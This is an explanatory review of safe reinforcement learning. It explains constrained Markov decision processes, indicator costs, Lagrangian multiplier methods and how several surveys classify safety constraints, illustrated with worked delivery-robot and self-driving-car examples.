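# Safe reinforcement learning surveys: types of safety constraint and the use of indicator-based violation signals

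## Rewards, costs and constraints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid injuring people, breaking equipment or violating other limits its designers have set. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the goal as maximising reward "while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment". Surveys classify the field differently, but much of the work starts from the same mathematical model, the constrained Markov decision process.

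### States, actions and returns

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a sequence of steps. At each step, the agent is in a state (for a delivery robot, its position, its battery level and the pedestrians nearby) and takes an action, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses actions using its policy, π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, so a policy can be partly random. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

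The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 does the shrinking, since a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1. Chance enters through the environment and often through the policy as well, so the same policy gives different returns on different runs, and what matters is the average, the expected return:

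$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that makes this number as large as possible.

### A separate cost and a limit on it

A designer could try to include safety in the reward by subtracting points for every accident. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving is the best policy. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, raises two objections to fixed fines. The first is that nobody can work out before training which fine will produce which collision rate, and a bad guess gives either an unsafe agent or one that fails to learn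 anything. The second is that a fine that eventually leads to good behaviour does not keep the agent safe while it is learning.

Their alternative is to fix the acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm find the fine. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) makes room for this by having the environment report a second number at each step, the cost c, alongside the reward. Expected cost has the same form as expected return, and the designer chooses a cost limit d:

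$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues sum cost over a finite episode without discounting, so J_C is the average total cost per episode, and the limit applies to that average. Other, stricter constraints apply to the probability of an accident or to every step.

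Under a limit, unlike a penalty, the agent gains nothing by lowering expected cost further once it is below d. Ray and colleagues think this matches how engineers treat safety requirements, where a system is safe enough past some point. They also address the objection that constraints only move the difficulty, because someone must still write the cost function and may leave out a hazard. They answer that people can teach costs by example, as they can rewards, and conjecture that a cost for hitting a human should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular widget. The objection still seems partly right, since a CMDP doesn't protect against hazards that its costs omit.

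The model predates its use with neural networks. Kushwaha and colleagues credit it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, which showed that finite problems of this kind have an optimal policy that can ignore the past but may have to choose actions at random. Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* introduced learning methods for problems with a second, constrained criterion, when most reinforcement learning considered only one. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm for neural-network policies that computes a new penalty at each update. Two years later Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They were surprised to find that simpler Lagrangian methods, explained below, did better than Constrained Policy Optimization on their tasks.

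### The indicator cost

The simplest cost is an indicator cost, which equals 1 when a violation occurs at a step and 0 otherwise. For example, a driver reversing towards a wall who can only detect contact gets a signal of 0 at a metre, 0 at a centimetre, and 1 on contact. A parking sensor that beeps faster as the car nears the wall gives the driver a dense signal, which varies at most steps and indicates how close the car is to a collision.

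A signal is sparse when it is zero at nearly every step and so gives little information about how near a violation is. How sparse an indicator cost is depends on the policy. If a robot spends half its time in a forbidden area, the cost is 1 at about half of its steps. A cost of 1 becomes less frequent as the policy improves, and can be very rare for an agent that is already nearly safe. Safety Gym uses indicator costs by default.

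### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes at the start of each episode. The fast route gives a reward of 10 and has a 0.2 probability of one collision. The slow route gives a reward of 6 and never has a collision. Each collision has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and the limit is 0.1 expected collisions per delivery.

Let p be the probability that the robot takes the fast route. Then

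$$J_R = 10p + 6(1-p) = 6+4p,\qquad J_C = 0.2p$$

The limit requires 0.2p ≤ 0.1, so p can be at most 0.5. Reward rises with p, so the best choice is p = 0.5. The robot then chooses between its two options with equal probability before each delivery, earns 8 on average and has 0.1 expected collisions.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected collisions | Within the limit of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 0.2 | No |
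| Always slow | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Each route half the time | 8 | 0.1 | Yes, exactly |

Without the coin, the robot would have to take the slow route every time and lose 2 units of reward. An ordinary Markov decision process never requires randomness, because some non-random policy is always among the best. The robot needs the coin with only one constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues link random optimal policies to problems with several. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives another one-constraint example with two states, and points out that banning random policies can reduce the reward by as much as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst.

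Little randomisation is needed, though. In *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Ross (1989) proved that an optimal policy for long-run average reward under K constraints never has to randomise in more than K states, provided the problem is finite and meets a condition on how its states are connected. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) gives a similar bound for discounted reward.

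Allowing random policies also makes the problem easier to solve. The robot's problem is a linear program in which the designer chooses two non-negative shares that add up to 1, so as to maximise a weighted sum under a linear limit. Kushwaha and colleagues set out the general version, in which the unknowns are the discounted frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state. This works for problems of moderate size with known transition probabilities. If the designer insists on a non-random policy, even checking whether one can meet the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Szepesvári remarks that random choices are hard to justify where people expect accountability and an explanation, as in autonomous driving. A random policy may also meet the limit only on average, and when the robot takes the fast route, its chance of a collision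 is still 0.2, twice the limit.

### The Lagrangian method

The linear program is impractical for large problems, so the usual substitute is to train the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can handle this combined reward, and a second procedure adjusts λ.

With a penalty of λ per collision, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.2λ and the slow route is worth 6. The two are equal at λ = 20, because the fast route earns 4 more units of reward but causes 0.2 more collisions, which is 20 units per extra collision. The fast route has the higher value when λ is below 20, and the slow route does when λ is above 20.

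The full Lagrangian also credits the agent with the cost that the limit allows:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

For the robot, the best achievable value of L for a given λ is the larger of 10 − 0.1λ (always fast) and 6 + 0.1λ (always slow). The first falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the larger of the two is lowest where they cross, at λ = 20. Both equal 8 there, which is also the reward of the best policy within the limit. This equality is called a zero duality gap, and Paternain and colleagues established it for a broad class of constrained problems in 2019.

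In practice nobody knows the right price beforehand, so the algorithm searches for it. After each round of policy training it measures expected cost and applies the update

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

where η is a step size. If cost exceeds the limit, λ goes up. If cost is under the limit, λ comes down, though never below zero. *SGPC* (2026), a recent method for stabilising safe reinforcement learning, still builds on this alternation between policy and multiplier.

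Finding the right multiplier does not guarantee a policy that satisfies the constraint. At λ = 20, every mixture of routes scores the same, including always taking the fast route, which breaks the limit. For this reason, Szepesvári calls the idea that the right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one "seriously flawed". *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) likewise gives a simple case in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy.

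The update can keep the robot switching between routes indefinitely. If λ starts at 0, with η = 15, and the robot settles on its best route in every round, it initially picks the fast one. Cost exceeds the limit by 0.1, so each update raises λ by 1.5. After thirteen updates λ is 19.5 and the fast route is still slightly better. The next update raises λ to 21, and the robot switches to the slow route. Cost is now 0.1 under the limit, so λ falls back to 19.5 and the robot returns to the fast route. This cycle then repeats. Averaged over rounds, reward tends to 8 and collisions to 0.1, but stopping training at any particular round produces a robot that always takes the same route, either the fast one or the slow one.

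A zero duality gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy converges, since the robot's gap is zero and its policy never settles. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) nevertheless cites the zero gap as the reason its method is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy given unlimited data. Szepesvári found the same pattern as the robot's in a simulation with one state and two actions, where only the quantity that changed slowly converged. Most papers change the multiplier slowly and the policy quickly, so the multiplier converges while the policy oscillates. One solution is to keep the policies from many rounds and draw one at random for each delivery. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the multiplier part of the state and keep updating it while the agent operates, so a single policy switches between behaviours as the multiplier changes.

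Neural-network policies usually change in small steps rather than flipping from one extreme to the other in a single round, but they oscillate too. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke and colleagues, 2020) traces this to the way the multiplier is updated. The multiplier accumulates past excesses, so it keeps rising while cost is above the limit, even if cost is already falling, and peaks only when cost falls back to the limit. The paper's remedy adds a term for the present excess and one for its rate of change, as in the controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature steady. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still reports oscillation and frequent violations with both the classical update and the improved one, though it is presenting a rival method.

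*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest test of the multiplier. It trains policies at 25 fixed multipliers on eight simulated tasks, then compares the best fixed value with the classical update and the version with added control terms. No method won consistently. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, all three finished above it on average, at about 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8. On another, the fixed multiplier finished at 4.75, far below the same limit. Results varied so much between runs that a method could keep to the limit on average while single runs broke it. The paper tests the added terms at only one setting, with the rate-of-change term switched off, so the comparison is weak evidence against using such terms in general.

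### Safety during training and after it

A finished policy can meet its limit even if it caused many accidents during training. If the robot in the example makes 100 deliveries per round, it takes the fast route for the first fourteen rounds and is expected to have 280 collisions, when the limit would have allowed 140. Those collisions hardly matter in a simulator, but they do matter in a street. OpenAI gives the similar example of a factory arm that flails at random early in training while people work nearby.

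The CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't provide a way to keep to them while learning. Raising the initial Lagrange multiplier only partly solves this problem. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, a large initial multiplier or learning rate may leave the agent with little reward, and a small one may lead to violations.

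The two kinds of safety therefore need separate measurements. For the finished policy, researchers report average cost per episode. For training, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies omit the cost rate and compare only the return and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run that swings between dangerous and overcautious behavior can have the same cost rate as a steady one. For example, the robot that alternates between its two routes from round to round would, in the long run, have the same cost rate as the robot that tosses a coin.

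## How the surveys classify safe reinforcement learning

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is also important that the system performs reasonably, respects safety constraints, or both. These requirements can apply during training, after it, or both. A method can therefore meet the definition without having a constraint. Most later surveys deal only with constraints, and they differ over which ones to count and how strictly an agent must satisfy them.

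### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

In 2015 the field had no accepted way of sorting its methods, so García and Fernández proposed one based on what each method changes. Methods in the first branch change the optimisation criterion, the quantity the agent tries to maximise. Methods in the second keep expected return as the criterion and change how the agent explores. García and Fernández admit that the branches overlap, because changing the criterion also changes how the agent explores. They therefore place a method in the second branch only if it leaves the criterion unchanged.

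They divide the optimisation branch into four groups: worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained and other criteria. The worst-case criterion judges a policy by the lowest return it can produce. Heger's 1994 example, which they reproduce, has three states and two policies, π and μ:

| Policy | Average return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

Ordinary reinforcement learning selects π because it is better by 1 on average, while the worst-case criterion selects μ because π's worst outcome is 266 lower.

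Heger also proposed a learning rule for this criterion that only lowers its estimate of an action's value, so a single bad outcome counts permanently. When Gaskett tried the rule in 2003, on a simulated cliff walk with random outcomes, it was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Heger's softer version ignores returns that occur with a probability below some α. Gaskett's version mixes the best and worst next actions in proportions that the designer chooses. At an even mix it was still about as pessimistic as Heger's rule, although the agent sometimes reached the goal. Other methods apply the worst case to the model of the environment. The designer doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly, so the agent maximises its expected return under the least favourable probabilities in a plausible set.

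The risk-sensitive criterion keeps the average but adjusts it for risk. In one common form the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi(R)-\beta\,\omega$$

where R is the return, ω is some measure of risk and β determines how much the risk counts. If ω is the variance of the return, this is the criterion that Markowitz proposed for investments in 1952. Howard and Matheson's version from 1972 uses an exponential, and for small β it comes to nearly the same thing:

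$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big(e^{\beta R}\big)\approx\mathbb{E}_\pi(R)+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

A negative β makes the agent cautious in the exponential form, whereas a positive β does so in the weighted sum. In García and Fernández's general definition, a positive β always means caution, which contradicts their expansion of the exponential form. Anyone who uses the survey's formula should check the sign of β.

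Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) used a different ω, the probability of ending in an error state. They calculated it from an indicator cost for reaching an error state, fourteen years before Safety Gym. García and Fernández point out that the usual learning methods have to visit error states, such as helicopter crashes or bankruptcies, repeatedly before they can estimate the risk. This weakness also matters for later methods that use such costs.

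The constrained criterion maximises expected return over only those policies that satisfy stated constraints, so the CMDP belongs here. In 2015, García and Fernández listed it as one of four groups but were not certain that it belonged in the optimisation branch, since the agent still maximises expected return. Their typical constraint sets a minimum expected return. This suits a designer who wants to improve a reasonably good policy by exploring, without letting performance fall too far. They also describe a system deployed at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance that learned to optimise tax collection under legal, business and resource constraints.

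They object to the constrained criterion for three reasons: a good threshold is hard to choose, the constraint doesn't prevent a disaster in the short term, and measuring risk by the return or its variance suits few dangerous tasks. The last objection is now much weaker, because a CMDP measures unsafe behaviour with a separate cost. The other two still apply to any limit on an average.

The remaining criteria come mostly from finance. One is the Sharpe ratio, the expected return divided by its standard deviation. In a portfolio test, an agent that maximised this ratio almost never bought the asset with a risk of default. The researchers suggested that other measures might be more prudent.

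In the exploration branch, the agent gets outside help or uses a measure of risk to decide which actions to try. Help can come as initial knowledge, as demonstrations from which the agent derives a policy, or as advice from a teacher during learning. For example, the winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition started an evolutionary search from neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. García and Fernández argue that some outside knowledge is necessary in a dangerous environment, because an agent that explores at random has to enter a bad state before it can label the state as bad. An agent that learns only from an indicator cost has the same problem. Initial knowledge alone doesn't solve it, since the agent can still enter bad states when it later explores beyond what it was given.

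### Limits on a whole episode and limits on each step

By 2021 the literature on the constrained criterion was large enough for its own survey, *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021). The survey starts from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) and covers model-free methods, which learn without a model of how the environment responds to actions. It therefore leaves out the worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria, and most methods that plan with a model. It classifies methods by whether their constraints are cumulative or instantaneous.

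A cumulative constraint limits a sum or a mean, such as a robot's total energy use. It can apply to the expected discounted total, the average per step, or the probability that the total passes a threshold. One example is a shared phone plan whose members may exceed their allotted portions only a limited number of times. An instantaneous constraint must hold at every step, as when a car must never take an action that could cause an accident.

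Liu and colleagues further divide instantaneous constraints into explicit ones, which can be checked by formula, and implicit ones, which can't. Storage capacity is an explicit constraint because the agent can calculate whether an action would exceed it. Network latency is implicit because it depends on the agent's actions in a way too complicated to write down, so the agent has to learn the relationship from data. This distinction gets less attention than the one between cumulative and instantaneous constraints, but it is more relevant to the cost signal. An agent can rule out an action that would violate an explicit constraint before taking it, but it has to judge implicit constraints from the results of earlier actions, which may reveal very little if the only feedback is an indicator cost. Liu and colleagues accept that model-free agents will inevitably violate constraints while they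 learn.

In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) focus on state-wise constraints, which are limits that apply at every step. They observe that most CMDP research enforced cumulative or chance constraints, while many critical constraints in practice depend only on the current state and allow no exceptions. In their example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, and one mistake is irreversible regardless of the robot's average record.

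The overview first fixes the safety constraint, then sorts 18 methods by when that constraint starts to hold. Seven aim only for a safe final policy, which the overview calls safety after convergence. These methods typically discourage unsafe behaviour with a safety critic, a learned function that predicts future violations from the current state and action. The agent can explore freely, so it learns efficiently. The other 11 methods also aim to keep every policy safe during training. Some define a set of policies known to be safe and project the agent back into it whenever it leaves, which requires a lot of prior knowledge. Others start with a safe policy and extend the safe set only when the agent has gathered enough evidence. They need less prior knowledge but explore even more cautiously.

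Zhao and colleagues also divide methods by structure. In a hierarchical agent, one policy proposes actions and a separate monitor corrects the unsafe ones. An end-to-end agent learns a single policy that is meant to respect the constraint without a monitor. The survey also lists the assumptions behind each method's guarantee. For training-time safety these are demanding, such as fully known dynamics, linear cost functions, or a safe initial policy. Some methods have no guarantee. One hierarchical method, Unrolling Safety Layer, had zero violations after convergence on a variety of benchmarks, but a formal guarantee would need a perfect safety critic. A method's category in this survey therefore shows what its designers intended, and its guarantee has to be checked separately.

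Brunke and colleagues surveyed safe learning in robotics from a control theory perspective in 2022. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the Brunke survey defines soft, probabilistic and hard constraints. These terms describe how firmly a constraint holds, but don't specify whether it covers a step or an episode. The Brunke survey also includes a large control literature that surveys of constrained policies mostly omit. Model predictive control, for example, uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again.

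### Sorting by research question and by formulation

Gu and colleagues organise about two decades of research around five questions, which they abbreviate to "2H3W" (two hows and three whats): how an agent can find a safe policy, how much training data that takes, what progress applications have made, what benchmarks allow a fair test, and what challenges remain. Their review covers more ground than any of the surveys above, including sample complexity and multi-agent benchmarks, but it is less useful for telling constraints apart. Their own formulation limits expected cumulative cost, and for other types of constraint they repeat the scheme of Liu and colleagues.

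The surveys give several definitions of safety that are hard to reconcile. Under one definition, an agent is safe if it never reaches states that people have labelled unsafe. Another requires it to act, reason and generalise in accordance with human desires, and a third requires its errors to be reversible. The surveys also warn that setting the cost limit d to zero in a CMDP may lead to poor reward, so a designer who wants no violations can't rely on this setting to produce a useful policy.

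Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the other recent surveys concentrate on methods, although a designer has to choose a formulation before choosing an algorithm. They cover only the constrained criterion, one of the four in the 2015 scheme, and identify seven common forms of constraint:

1. Expected cumulative: the average total cost of an episode stays within a limit.
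2. State constraint: the average number of steps in the unsafe set stays within a limit, with later steps counting for less.
3. Joint chance constraint: the probability of entering the unsafe set at any time in the episode stays within a limit.
4. Expected instantaneous: at each step, the average cost at that step stays within that step's limit.
5. Almost surely cumulative: the total cost of an episode stays within a limit with probability 1.
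6. Almost surely instantaneous, fixed limit: the cost at every step stays within the same limit with probability 1.
7. Almost surely instantaneous, varying limit: the same requirement, but the limit can change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road.

The entries differ mainly in whether they limit the total cost or the cost at each step, and whether they do so on average, up to some probability or with certainty. Two start from an unsafe set instead of a general cost. The list omits some combinations, such as a constraint that the cost at each step should stay low with, say, 95% probability, which Liu and colleagues include. The fourth formulation covers this constraint if the cost is an indicator, because the average of a number that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1.

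Wachi and colleagues also explain how the formulations relate mathematically, which the other surveys do not. They show that two of the seven are general enough that the rest are special cases of them or have conservative approximations in their terms. This can matter more to a designer than the list itself, because an algorithm for one formulation may also solve another.

### Two surveys from 2026

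The survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, revised in April 2026, assumes the expected cumulative limit unless it states otherwise. It groups the alternatives under five headings: instantaneous constraints, probability of failure, risk measures, a multi-objective viewpoint and temporal logic. It also has the most practical examples of the surveys covered here. Motor torque, drug doses and power grid voltage need instantaneous limits, because exceeding them even once can do serious harm. Landing a spacecraft or keeping a walking robot balanced needs a limit on the probability of failure.

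Under risk measures, they include conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst α% of cases. When the delivery robot from the previous section tosses a coin to choose its route, it has one collision on 10% of deliveries. The average is therefore 0.1 collisions per delivery, but the CVaR over the worst 10% of deliveries is 1. A CVaR limit of 0.5 would allow the robot to take the fast route at most a quarter of the time. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such limits often don't fit the linear structure that makes CMDPs tractable, and need specialised algorithms.

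Any safe learning problem can be described as a trade-off between reward and cost, in which the limit picks one point, so their multi-objective heading doesn't really name a type of constraint. They suggest encoding an instantaneous limit by sending the agent to a permanent failure state, with a heavy penalty, after any violation, though they acknowledge that in practice many systems leave these limits to an external mechanism that blocks or corrects unsafe actions. Their encoding requires someone to choose the size of the penalty, which is the problem with fixed penalties that led Ray and colleagues to prefer constraints.

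The survey also covers several agents learning together, where each agent's safety depends on what the others do. It describes this area as underexplored, and three of its five open problems are about multi-agent learning.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, drops the usual assumption in safe reinforcement learning that the environment stays the same. If a self-driving car learns under a limit of 40 miles per hour, that limit may be dangerous on a motorway, where other traffic is faster, and off-road, where the car should go much slower. He therefore sorts constraints by whether they can change. A predefined constraint has a fixed cost function and a fixed limit. A partially adjustable constraint lets one of them change, and an adjustable constraint lets both change, either with time or with the data. He lists performance-based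 constraints separately. Under these, a new policy counts as safe if it performs better than the old one, which is close to the 2015 survey's constraint requiring a minimum expected return. He objects that performance-based constraints ignore hazards unrelated to performance.

He also sorts 11 methods by how they adapt. Some keep the agent in familiar regions that the change hasn't affected. Others update the policy as new data arrive, work out which of several possible environments the agent is now in, or try to predict the next change. Slow adaptation can be dangerous, so Tomashevskiy suggests treating adaptation time as a constraint, which he hasn't found anyone doing. He leaves out multi-agent learning and agents' tendency to forget earlier tasks.

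Only two of the 11 methods provide what he calls hard guarantees, and both require specifying beforehand what the agent must reach and what it must avoid. He explains that a hard constraint requires knowing which states and actions will be safe for the agent's whole lifetime, and this is usually unknown in a changing environment. Most of the methods also assume that quantities such as performance change smoothly, so they suit slow changes better than sudden ones.

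### The same words with different meanings

The table matches the categories as closely as their definitions allow. Quotation marks show where the authors use the word "hard".

| Survey | Limit on an episode's total | Limit on a probability | Limit at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández | Constrained criterion, often a "hard" floor on expected return | Chance version of that floor; probability of an error state as a risk-sensitive penalty | No separate category |
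| Liu and colleagues | Cumulative: discounted or mean-valued | Cumulative: probabilistic | Instantaneous: explicit or implicit, including limits that hold with some probability |
| Gu and colleagues | Expected cumulative | As in Liu and colleagues | As in Liu and colleagues |
| Zhao and colleagues | Cumulative, outside the survey's scope | Chance, outside the survey's scope | State-wise, "hard" |
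| Wachi and colleagues | Expected cumulative; state constraint; almost surely cumulative | Joint chance | Expected instantaneous; almost surely instantaneous, in two versions |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | Expected cumulative, sometimes "hard" | Probability of failure | Instantaneous, "hard" |
| Tomashevskiy | Expected or cumulative guarantee | Probabilistic guarantee | Probabilistic guarantee for each state, "hard" |

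The surveys use "hard" in different senses. García and Fernández use it for a minimum expected return that must always be met, as opposed to one that may be missed with a small probability. Individual episodes can still fall below this minimum. For Zhao and colleagues, a hard constraint limits the cost of every transition. Kushwaha and colleagues use the word in this strict sense when they discuss instantaneous limits, but elsewhere they also call a limit on expected cost hard, because it isn't a penalty that the agent can trade against reward. An agent can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still have collisions.

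Tomashevskiy calls a guarantee hard if it holds for each state with some probability. Brunke and colleagues put probabilistic constraints on a separate level from hard ones, so his hard guarantees would seem to belong one level lower in their scheme. The meaning of "soft" also varies, since Tomashevskiy applies it both to methods that limit an expectation and to methods that limit a probability.

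The surveys also use "instantaneous" for different kinds of constraint. Suppose a robot goes through a doorway at its fifth step and has a 0.1 chance of bumping into someone there, at a cost of 1, and that the limit is 0.1 at every step. The average cost at the fifth step is 0.1, so the robot satisfies the expected instantaneous constraint of Wachi and colleagues. It also satisfies the kind of probabilistic instantaneous constraint that Liu and colleagues describe, if the designer tolerates a 10% chance of a violation. But it breaks the instantaneous constraint of Kushwaha and colleagues, and the state-wise one, because a collision has a cost of 1, which is above the limit.

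Each survey defines its terms, so the ambiguity mainly matters when readers compare results across papers. Two methods with "hard" or "instantaneous" constraints may differ in whether violations can happen at all.

### Requirements that fit the numerical scheme badly

Some safety requirements don't reduce easily to a limit on cost. Wachi and colleagues describe four and leave them outside their mathematical framework.

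A limit on the variance of the return is popular in finance, where an investor may accept a lower average for steadier results. It fits CMDPs badly because variance doesn't add up over steps as cost does, and the variance of a mix of policies isn't the average of their variances. The delivery robot always earns 10 on the fast route and 6 on the slow one, so each route alone has zero variance in reward, but choosing between them with a coin flip gives a variance of 4. The expected cost of choosing between two policies this way is halfway between their expected costs, and the linear program for CMDPs depends on this.

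The example also shows why low variance is a poor substitute for safety. A variance limit of 1 would rule out the coin toss but let the robot take the fast route every time, which causes twice as many collisions. García and Fernández note more generally that a policy with little variance can carry a large risk. They add that variance penalises unexpectedly good returns as much as bad ones and can hide rare disasters. They also note that finding the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard in general.

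Returnability requires that the agent always be able to get back to a safe starting state. Ordinary reinforcement learning often assumes that every state is reachable from every other, but a crashed helicopter can't return to flight. Moldovan and Abbeel dropped this assumption and restricted the agent to policies that preserve the ability to return with a probability the user chooses. In a related idea, Ryabko and Hutter call an environment recoverable if the best policy is still achievable after any finite series of wrong actions.

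Because a cost counts what happens to the agent, it can miss a loss of returnability, which depends on what the agent could still do. A robot that rolls down a ramp too steep to climb hasn't hit anything, and its cost may stay at zero for the rest of the episode. The designer could declare the bottom of the ramp unsafe, but only after working out that no sequence of actions leads back up. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent may discover this only by going down. The problem is easier with a model of the environment, and Moldovan and Abbeel formulated it so that linear programming can solve it.

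Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as "always avoid region X unless Y happens". An ordinary cost depends only on the current state and action, which may not be enough to tell whether such a rule has been broken. If a warehouse robot may enter the loading bay only after a green signal, the same position in the bay is allowed on one run and forbidden on another. The usual solution, which Kushwaha and colleagues outline, is to translate the rule into an automaton that tracks how much of the rule the agent has satisfied, and to add the automaton's current state to the environment's state. The loading bay rule needs only one extra bit, which records whether the signal has been green. An indicator cost can then be 1 whenever the robot is in the bay and the bit is still 0. Another option is to use the rule to build a shield, which blocks actions that would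 break the rule.

So temporal rules fit the scheme after translation, but they require a larger state. Rules in natural language fit less easily. Wachi and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues (2021) that states constraints in ordinary sentences, and they consider the approach promising because the general public can use it and language models have improved greatly. But an instruction to keep away from the loading bay when it is busy can't be turned into a cost until a person or a model decides what counts as busy. If that decision is wrong, the agent can satisfy its numerical constraint and still violate the instruction.

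## Constraints on accumulated cost and on cost at each step

Five of the seven constraint forms in the survey by Wachi and colleagues apply to any numerical cost, such as seconds, degrees or collisions. They limit either the total cost or the cost at each step, and the limit must hold either on average or almost surely (with probability 1). An almost-sure limit on the cost at each step can be fixed or change.

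### Five limits on one car trip

Suppose a self-driving car makes the same ten-minute trip every day, with five minutes in town followed by five on a motorway. Each minute is one step. The cost c of a step is the number of seconds the car spends too close to the vehicle in front during that minute. The discount factor γ is 1, so late costs count as much as early ones.

The most common form limits the expected sum, as in an ordinary CMDP:

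$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

With d = 45, the car can follow too closely for an average of 45 seconds per trip. Those seconds can all fall within one minute, and some trips can exceed 45 seconds if others stay below.

A limit on the expected cost at each step replaces the single number d with a limit d_t for every step:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(s_t,a_t)\big]\le d_t\quad\text{for every }t$$

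Suppose the limit is 3 seconds for each minute in town and 6 seconds for each minute on the motorway. The car can no longer use its whole allowance in one minute. But each limit still applies to an average over trips, so the car can exceed the limit in the third minute of Monday's trip if the third minutes of other trips keep the average within it.

The almost-sure sum applies to every trip separately:

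$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big]=1$$

Now no trip may include more than 45 seconds of tailgating, although the car may still do all of it in one minute.

An almost-sure limit at each step rules that out too. It can be fixed,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le d\big]=1\quad\text{for every }t$$

or it can change from step to step:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le d_t\big]=1\quad\text{for every }t$$

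Under a fixed limit, the car may never exceed 6 seconds in any minute. But it could use all 6 seconds in each of the ten minutes, and the total of 60 would break the limit of 45 on the sum. A limit that changes can hold every trip to 3 seconds per minute in town and 6 on the motorway.

The table compares four ways of driving. All of them average 45 seconds per trip.

| Seconds too close | Expected sum (45) | Expected, each step (3, then 6) | Almost-sure sum (45) | Almost-sure, each step (6) | Almost-sure, each step (3, then 6) |
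|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per minute in town, 6 on the motorway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 per minute in town, 3 on the motorway | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 45 in one motorway minute, otherwise none | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| On one trip in ten, 30 per minute in town and 60 on the motorway; otherwise none | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The car in the last row meets both limits on averages, although on one trip in ten it tailgates for seven and a half minutes out of ten.

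Most of the algorithms the survey lists constrain the expected sum of costs. There are 23 of these, compared with four for the expected cost at each step, two for the almost-sure sum, eight for fixed almost-sure limits and two for changing ones. One reason is that expected cost adds up in the same way as expected return, which makes it convenient to work with. When both use the same discount factor, the Lagrangian method can combine them into a single reward. Wachi and colleagues also say that almost-sure constraints usually produce safer behaviour but less reward.

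### What an average hides

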